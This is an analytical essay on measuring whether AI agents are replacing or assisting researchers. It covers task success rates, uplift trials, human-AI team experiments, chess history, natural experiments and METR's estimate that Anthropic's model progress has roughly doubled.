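By October, agents were completing the longer tasks without help more often than they had completed the shorter ones in March. They still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks and nearly two thirds of the longer ones.

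Human help made a large difference. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that proportion held in March, when 13% of these tasks succeeded without help, then more than 26% succeeded in total. This is evidence that AI was assisting researchers rather than replacing them, though some of the tasks might have succeeded without the interventions. For example, a researcher may interrupt an agent because the plan has changed.

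Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A single average would hide this difference, and the hard tasks may be the ones that delay a project.

OpenAI also used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its agents produced. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but it is weak evidence by itself because plans are short. Deciding to drop a project may take one sentence, even if the project's code runs to thousands of lines. Counting decisions and recording who made each one would be more informative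 than counting words.

### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably keep many that they expect an agent to fail. If they delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would complete 23% of all such tasks without help.

Changes in what people delegate can also create a trend. Suppose that agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine in March, the success rate is 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and delegate more routine tasks, so that these make up 72% of the total by October, the rate rises to 46%. In this example, the change in tasks alone produces OpenAI's two figures for the shorter tasks.

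The success rate probably understates the agents' progress. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would lower the rate. Sorting the tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI could remove most of it by keeping a random sample of the tasks from March and giving them to the latest agents every few months.

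The September analysis also introduces error by leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 out of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, the number of successes could be from 32 to 62. Exploratory research is especially likely to be left out, because it is often unclear for months whether it worked, so the remaining tasks are more clear-cut than research as a whole.

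### Why agent runtime and lines of code say little about replacement

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that people worked. Before June, the agents had worked less than people. Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents active at once on its most-used internal platform.

Like the six-to-one ratio that Wilmers and colleagues reported at Anthropic, these numbers are consistent with both replacement and assistance. An hour of agent runtime also doesn't represent a fixed amount of useful work. Ten agents that fail at the same problem add ten times as much runtime as one, and agents that worked half as fast would need twice the runtime for the same output. The figures can't be used to rank the companies either, because Anthropic's ratio covers interactive agents across the whole company and OpenAI's 3.1 covers only its research organisation.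 Spending on agents has similar problems as a measure.

The share of code that AI writes is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Suppose that writing code used to take 30% of a project's time and Claude now does 80% of the writing instantly. This saves 24% of the project's time, so by Amdahl's law the project runs only 1/(1 − 0.24) ≈ 1.3 times as fast.

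AI's share of the code can also rise mostly because AI adds code that isn't needed. If a program needs 100 lines, AI might write 50 of them plus 400 lines of optional extras. AI has then written 450 of 500 lines, or 90%, but people still wrote half of the lines the program needed. A post on the Redwood Research blog gives this reason for its guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

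OpenAI's September report shows AI replacing people at one task, the technical support that colleagues used to give each other. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel where people answered them. Members of the team that cancelled its sessions kept their jobs and spent the time on other improvements to their systems. OpenAI's survey on trading headcount for AI comes closer to measuring whether the people themselves are still needed.

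### Academic scientists

Far less is known about scientists outside AI companies, because no employer records every agent they run. The largest study with both usage data and a survey of the same group is *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026). All three authors work for OpenAI, Liao as a contractor. They analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists in seven fields, from biology to mathematics, 251 of whom also answered a survey. The scientists were in a programme that gives academic researchers free access to ChatGPT. To protect their privacy, the team saw only the categories of research activity that an automated classifier assigned to the messages.

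Scientists mostly used ChatGPT for reading and writing, which made up 28% and 27% of the average scientist's messages. 68% of scientists also sent at least three messages exploring or refining an idea. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had in 36% of the messages about ideas, gave it a specific problem to help with in 35%, and asked it to propose research questions in 23%. Early in a project, scientists who were looking for a direction often asked AI what to investigate, but later, when they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves.

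The 23% deserves attention because choosing questions is the part of research that people are supposed to keep. But a scientist who asks AI for a research question may not use it. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao considers it an open question how many of AI's ideas end up in finished papers. That number would indicate replacement much better than the number of requests does.

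After about a third of their requests to ChatGPT, scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise what it had produced. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests that AI was assisting them, because they added most where the work was hardest. However, the other two thirds can't be counted as work that AI did alone, because a scientist who rewrites a bad paragraph themselves or gives up also sends no follow-up.

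The survey results are less reliable. Respondents estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as fast at work of the same quality, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. About 45% also said the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. The sample consists of people who signed up for an AI programme. The classifier could not be checked against human judgement because nobody read the messages. The finding that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field is a forecast. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), respondents imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI and estimated when it would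 arrive with AI.

The study also can't show how much of science AI does, because it counts messages instead of working time. A biologist who spends four days at the bench and one at a computer may send messages only on the computer day. Those messages would mostly be about reading and writing, and the bench work wouldn't appear in the data.

In Google's survey *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If AI makes tasks 1.9 times as fast, those tasks used to take about 15 hours, or a third of a 45-hour week. This estimate is rough because it combines two different groups of scientists and relies on their own impressions, but it suggests that in 2026 AI had not sped up most of a typical scientist's weekly work. The scientists in Google's survey put most of the time they saved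 into more research, and they reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

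## Testing what is lost when people or AI are removed

Records of who does which tasks can't show whether the work still needs people. The most direct test is to take the people away. Experimenters give the same tasks to people alone, to AI alone and to people working with AI, and then compare the scores:

What people add = team score − AI-only score

What AI adds = team score − people-only score

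People improve the results if AI is assisting them, but if AI has replaced them, they add nothing or make the results worse on work that is representative of research. The scores in this table are invented.

| Situation | People alone | AI alone | Together | What people add | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is weak | 60 | 20 | 65 | 45 | 5 |
| AI is useful | 60 | 50 | 85 | 35 | 25 |
| AI beats people | 60 | 75 | 90 | 15 | 30 |
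| People add nothing | 60 | 92 | 92 | 0 | 32 |
| People get in the way | 60 | 95 | 90 | −5 | 30 |

In the third row, AI alone scores higher than people alone, but removing the people would still lower the team's score from 90 to 75. The gain from adding AI is a poor guide to whether AI is replacing people, because it is about 30 points in each of the last three rows. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases if they only compared people with and without AI.

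An average across tasks can hide the work that matters most. Suppose people add nothing to the scores on nine tasks and 50 points to the score on a tenth, for an average of 5 points. If the tenth task is choosing which experiment to run, the other nine may be worthless without it. The test should include whole projects as well as separate tasks.

The test also needs enough projects to distinguish a small contribution from none. With 25 projects and a standard deviation of 20 points in what people add, people might still be adding about 8 points on average even if the measured average were zero.

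Chan and colleagues recommend that experimenters set rules in advance for how people and AI work together, because the meaning of the result depends on them. If people mostly review AI's work and the team beats AI alone, human checking still improves the results. If people and AI simply divide up the tasks, a higher team score doesn't show whether checking helps. Companies have reasons to keep either result private, since a win for the teams would undermine their marketing of AI agents and a win for AI alone could alarm the public about unemployment.

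Most experiments so far have left out one of the three groups.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), compared people working with and without AI. In early 2025, the METR team recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and the team randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

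Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers were free to ignore AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so they must have misjudged when to use it. AI also had less room to help because the developers knew their projects very well, and the projects had high standards and averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for other settings or later models.

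The METR study had 16 developers, so even the direction of the effect was uncertain. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimated a 66% to 79% probability that AI really slowed developers down, assuming that results would vary between repeats of the trial as much as they do in medicine and economics. Whichever way the true effect goes, the gap between how fast developers worked and how fast they felt they worked is a reason to distrust people's own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

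The models in the trial are now far out of date. METR started a larger trial later in 2025, and its raw results suggested a speedup. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included zero.

These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made doing tasks without AI less attractive. METR, as quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, also redesigned the experiment because some developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task had taken.

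Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them but doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer leaves 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the measurement, only 20 of the remaining 70 benefit, and the measured saving falls to 14%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models were speeding developers up materially but that this type of trial had become unreliable. Developers' refusals to work without AI show that the trial's pay didn't make up for losing it, but they don't show that AI could have done the work without the developers.

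### The disappearing baseline

People who normally work with AI may also have got worse at working without it. *Cyborg evals* argues that this makes it nearly impossible to measure how long a task takes an unaided engineer, and gives the example of a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 without AI. If it takes four hours with AI, AI makes today's engineers five times as fast as they are without it, but only twice as fast as engineers were in 2024. Both numbers are valid, but only the second measures how much faster the work has become.

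The test for replacement avoids this problem because it compares teams of people and AI to AI working alone. Nobody has to work without AI, so developers have less reason to refuse to take part. Experimenters who only want to know what people add can leave out the group of unaided people.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided asking people to give up AI by randomly giving them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

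This is strong evidence that the newer model was more useful for this task, but the speedup comes from comparing two kinds of team. The newer model may have made people's ideas more valuable, or it could have done nearly as well without them. To find out which, experimenters would have to compare each team with its model working alone on the same task.

These tests don't have to be expensive. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving engineers 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI, and repeating this for every important new model. That would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. Running the AI alone on the same tasks would add computing costs but no wages.

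### AI alone against skilled people

Other experiments compare AI alone with people alone. In METR's November 2026 tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models did less well on tasks that are hard to score, though they were improving at those too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

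Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but they can't do this as easily for research taste. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore be faster than progress on research as a whole.

METR (2026) reached a similar judgement about Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the strongest models, before Anthropic released it. METR found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain. Anthropic supplied some of the evidence and could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

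Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six AI models met the standard for employees on the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI's proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the political scientist but mostly failed to choose better questions. A team in which the political scientist chose the question and AI designed the study should beat either alone, so this result favours assistance over replacement.

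That advantage may not last. Hall and Myers also cite an analysis of AI's "experimental research taste", according to which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. One explanation for the different results is that machine learning researchers can often recognize a good experiment within hours, whereas political scientists may disagree for years about whether a question was worth asking.

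### When people make a team worse

A team of people and AI sometimes scores lower than the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had tested people, AI and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

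The average combines two opposite results. Adding AI usually helped when people were better at the task, but adding people usually hurt when AI was better. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so removing the people would have raised the score by four points. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%, so removing the people would have lowered the score by 17 points.

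These opposite results make sense if people who are good at a task can also tell when AI is wrong. The people judging hotel reviews often couldn't, so they overruled AI when it was right. A better division of labour might have avoided the loss, for example by letting people overrule AI only on the kinds of review they judged better than it did.

Most of the experiments asked people to choose between a few fixed answers, as in the hotel reviews, so they don't show that scientists get in AI's way. Research involves creating things as well as choosing between answers. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creating something, such as a text or an image. In those, teams tended to do slightly better than either people or AI alone, although the difference could have been due to chance. The meta-analysis also predates AI agents that can carry out a long project.

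Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested how much people contribute to decisions when they work with such an agent. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the analysts had to make a judgement call, the experimenters randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time.

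If each choice had two equally attractive options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time by chance. An 86% agreement rate would then mean that the agent determined about 72% of the choices, since 72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%. The analysts formally made every decision, but most would have gone the other way if the agent had favoured the other option.

Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because there is often more than one reasonable way to do an analysis. Anthropic therefore measured the agent's influence, not the analysts' value. Still, a person who makes the final decision may add little to it. Anyone who counts decisions to judge whether AI is replacing researchers should also check how often people change AI's recommendations and whether the changes improve the result.

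### What happened in chess

Chess has already gone through the whole sequence in the table of invented scores. Until the mid-1990s, the best human players were better than any computer. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 but lost to an improved version in 1997.

In 1998, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers may have narrowed the gap, but neither man played against a computer alone, so the match isn't evidence that a person and a computer together were better than a computer by itself.

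That evidence comes mainly from "freestyle" chess tournaments, which people, computers and teams of both could enter. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that teams had dominated even the strongest machines. In 2014, according to the writer Kevin Kelly, teams won 53 games in a freestyle tournament and computers playing alone won 42. By 2017, a computer playing alone had won a major freestyle event.

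These tournaments suggest that teams led computers for about ten years, from 2005 or somewhat earlier until the mid-2010s, rather than for decades, as people sometimes say. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the number of wins in 2014 depends on how many teams and computers entered, and the amateurs in 2005 could compare the suggestions of several programs, which a single program couldn't do. To measure what the amateurs themselves added, the organisers would have needed a computer-only entry with the same machines and programs, and a simple rule for choosing between the programs' suggestions.

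In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use computers. Nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, which suggests that people now add little, though the results may not show everything they add. If computers already play well enough never to lose, a person who finds slightly better moves will still only draw.

Some research tasks resemble chess in having a clear goal and a quick, reliable score. One is making a program run faster, as in METR's pilot with Fable 5. AI could pass through the team period quickly on such tasks. But scientists also have to decide which problems are worth working on, persuade colleagues that a result is real, and may wait a year to learn whether a decision was good. Chess players don't have to do these things, and people could go on contributing to this part of research after AI had taken over the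 rest.

The order of events in chess is more useful to a forecaster than the dates. Teams of people and machines still outperformed machines alone years after a machine had beaten the world champion. So when AI first beats the best scientists at some part of research, scientists may still be contributing to it. How long teams stay ahead will depend on how quickly AI improves at the things people still do better, and the chess record isn't a basis for predicting that in biology or machine learning.

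### Asking researchers what they would give up

Asking people about hypothetical trades takes far fewer resources than running an experiment. OpenAI did this in its November 2026 study of research at the company. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent, out of 101, would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, the most capable ones available.

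This implies that the typical respondent considered agents very valuable. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents can match ten without them only if each person does 10/6 ≈ 1.7 times as much. The implied gain is smaller if people on large teams get in each other's way. For example, if output rises only with the square root of the team's size, agents need to make the team about 1.3 times as productive to compensate for losing four people.

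The answer depends on six people still being there to use the agents, so it doesn't show that agents can replace 40% of researchers. It also doesn't show that the other 60% are essential. In each of the table's three invented teams, six people with agents produce as much as ten without, so all three would accept the same trade.

| What agents do | Ten people, no agents | Six people with agents | Ten people with agents | Agents alone |
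|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply what each person produces | 100 | 100 | 167 | 0 |
| Add a fixed amount of output | 100 | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Do nearly everything | 100 | 100 | 103 | 95 |

If agents only multiply what people produce, output falls to zero when all the people leave. If agents do nearly everything, output falls by 8%, from 103 to 95, which would count as replacement by Cotra's 25% criterion. A survey about giving up 40% of a team can't distinguish these cases.

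The agents had a low success rate on longer tasks, so the last case is unlikely. Researchers interviewed for the same study also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor AI-generated work.

The answers have other weaknesses. Nobody had to carry out the trade, and respondents may have imagined losing their least productive colleagues, who account for less than 40% of the team's output. They may also have made different assumptions about what the team would use without frontier agents. Giving up all AI is a much greater loss than going back to last year's model. It is also hard to tell from the median how much the answers varied. Nearly everyone may have chosen about 40%, or a large minority may have been willing to give up almost the whole team.

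Asking people how many colleagues they would trade for AI has an advantage over asking how much faster they work, because it makes them think about value. In its own survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguishes value from speed, since AI can help someone quickly build an elaborate dashboard that hardly matters to the project.

OpenAI could learn more by also asking employees how much of its usual progress their team would make if everyone on it left for three months and the agents carried on. Employees would probably find this hard to answer, and some would have a stake in the answer. But a rise in their estimates from 10% to 70% over a year would be a clearer warning of replacement than any change in the 40%.

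### Outages and other natural experiments

Sometimes an accident or a government decision removes AI without an experimenter arranging it. On 12 June 2026, a United States export-control order shut off Claude Fable 5, and developers who were using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. They regained access on 1 July.

Yining Hua of Harvard used this interruption to measure how much the better model had helped. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about Hua's paper, reports that the rate at which projects accepted developers' changes barely changed. Five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably raise it either. Starting to use a coding agent made a much bigger difference than the choice of model.

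If AI were doing the work by itself, a weaker model should have reduced output noticeably. The small effect would make sense if people limited the pace, for instance because they still had to review every change. This is only weak evidence for assistance, because there are other explanations. Opus 4.8 may have been good enough for most of these tasks, or developers may have saved their hardest problems until Fable 5 returned. The number of accepted changes also doesn't measure how difficult or valuable each one was.

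A complete outage would test how much people depend on AI. Output would probably fall sharply at first, because people would have to change their habits and might have lost some skills. This wouldn't show that AI had replaced them, since a power cut also stops most laboratories and electricity hasn't replaced scientists.

Periods when people are absent and AI keeps running, such as holidays, strikes and illness, provide more useful evidence of replacement. A company could compare its agents' progress during a two-week shutdown with their progress in two ordinary weeks, as long as the agents had the same computing power and permissions in both periods.

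Results from the first few days without people would be weak evidence, because the agents could still be working through instructions that people had left behind. The test is whether the agents find worthwhile new work once those instructions run out. If useful output is normal on the third day but has fallen to a tenth of that by the fourteenth, the agents were relying on decisions people had already made. If output holds up for months, they may not need people to make those decisions.

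Economists have used scientists' deaths to measure what individual scientists contribute. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and found a lasting drop of 5% to 8% in their collaborators' quality-adjusted output. A similar study could compare groups that rely heavily on AI with groups that use little. If losing a leading scientist came to matter less in the groups that rely on AI, that would be a sign of replacement, but if it came to matter more, AI would be making the best scientists more valuable.

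## Measuring whether research is going faster and what limits it

Few companies will send their researchers home to find out whether AI can do without them. Far more of them measure how much faster AI makes their research. People often confuse three kinds of speedup here:

- A task speedup is how much faster someone finishes one piece of work.
- A labour uplift is how much more a researcher gets done across the whole job.
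- A progress speedup is how much faster the research itself advances, for example how quickly a company's models improve.

Suppose AI cuts the time it takes to code an experiment from five hours to one, a fivefold task speedup. If coding took up half of a researcher's week, the bottleneck formula gives a labour uplift of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/5) ≈ 1.7. Experiments also need computing power, so progress may grow more slowly than labour. If it grows with the square root of labour, the progress speedup is √1.7 ≈ 1.3. A company could truthfully report any of these three numbers as AI's effect on its research.

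Labour uplift also has two versions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial" uplift as AI being as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. A fourfold "parallel" uplift is as useful as having four times as many employees. Serial uplift is worth more because people in larger teams duplicate each other's work. If each doubling of staff raises output by only 50%, a company would need about 3.3 times as many people to match a twofold serial uplift.

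### Why a large speedup isn't replacement

To tell whether AI is replacing researchers, we need to know whether progress still depends on the number of researchers. Suppose two laboratories have 100 researchers each, AI has raised the total research labour in each tenfold, and the rate of progress grows with the square root of that labour. Both laboratories then make progress about 3.2 times as fast as they did without AI.

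In the first laboratory, AI lets each person do ten times as much. If half the researchers leave, progress slows by 29%, and if they all leave, it stops. In the second, AI does the work of 900 researchers by itself, and the 100 people add their own work. Losing half of the people slows progress by 3%, and losing all of them slows it by 5%. AI has replaced the researchers only in the second laboratory, but no measurement of speed could distinguish the two.

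### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of a speedup in progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

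Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls AECI. METR estimated that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

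The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to each other. Other assumptions about difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly sped up.

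The estimate also depends on which past rate of progress serves as the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, while the industry's typical rate had been 13.6. Anthropic would then be improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but only 1.4 times as fast as developers in general used to. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

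METR also considered evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They were unsure how far this applied to less clearly defined work.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

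METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration, though that had been a plausible explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of computing power for that model. It also suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which is harder to rule out.

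METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but subjectively estimates that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

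The evidence from the interviews is mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the second researcher was right, progress at Anthropic still depended on the number of people, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were replacing scientists.

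METR could only compare Anthropic with its own past, and much else changed in the same period. There was no control group, which would have been a second Anthropic that hired the same people and bought the same chips but didn't use AI. Anthropic could get closer to a controlled comparison by giving each new model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others. Teams share code and results, so this would probably understate the effect, but it would be better evidence than a before-and-after comparison.

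Outsiders can't check the 80% either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

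A case from August shows how much a company's choice of what to publish can affect readers' estimates of the speedup from AI. According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speedup in the public version of a report as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Both versions are consistent with a speedup just below 2, but a reader of the public one could reasonably have guessed 1.3.

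In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Under the doubling rule in Anthropic's policy, speed alone can meet that threshold. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. This finding is better evidence about replacement than the 1.9 figure, and it favours assistance as of October 2026.

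### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has nearly doubled the speed of progress, it must have raised labour by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that power. Suppose that the two used to contribute equally to progress and that training power keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to be *r* times as fast, algorithms must then improve 2*r* − 1 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise by a factor of (2*r* − 1)². The table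 applies this formula to several of METR's figures, assuming that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Progress speedup (r) | Speedup needed in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3.0 | 5.0 | 25 |

If AI caused only 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the labour uplift is about 6 instead of 7.8. Cotra's estimate is about 10, because researchers find the easy improvements first and then need more and more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain. Because the formula squares any error in the speedup of algorithms, METR's fairly modest range for progress becomes a tenfold range for labour.

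### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI speeds them up. In an Anthropic system card (a document that accompanies a new model), cited by wunan on the forum LessWrong, heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. By March 2026, the median in the company's survey was 4x, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). In October, employees voting by emoji reaction in informal Slack polls estimated an average uplift of about 12x from the best internal model.

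That last figure is close to Cotra's 10, as Cotra notes. The match is weak confirmation, because the formula could also have matched a survey result of 3 or 25. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, since people had put little thought into their answers.

METR had criticised a more formal survey a few months earlier. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR also cited its earlier research on how badly people judge such things, including the trial where developers felt faster but worked more slowly. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which would move the result of a 20-person survey by five percentage points.

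METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also pointed out a gap in the argument: AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Surveying researchers only about whether AI could replace one of them would not detect such a speedup.

Respondents may also interpret the question differently. Someone who does half of their work 12 times as fast has a labour uplift of only 1.8, but might still answer "12" after a good day of coding. Redwood Research doubted that AI had given Anthropic a fourfold serial uplift and asked how employees had understood the question. A better survey question would use Redwood's own definition and ask whether respondents would rather keep today's AI or have no AI and do everything four times as fast.

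Even if the employees' estimate of a fourfold labour uplift were right, it wouldn't contradict Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. By Cotra's method, an uplift of that size makes algorithms improve twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

### From lines of code to research speed

Kwa tried to estimate the labour uplift without relying on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

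Kwa first assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that new code is as good as old code. In a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas), eight times as much code then raises a researcher's output by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

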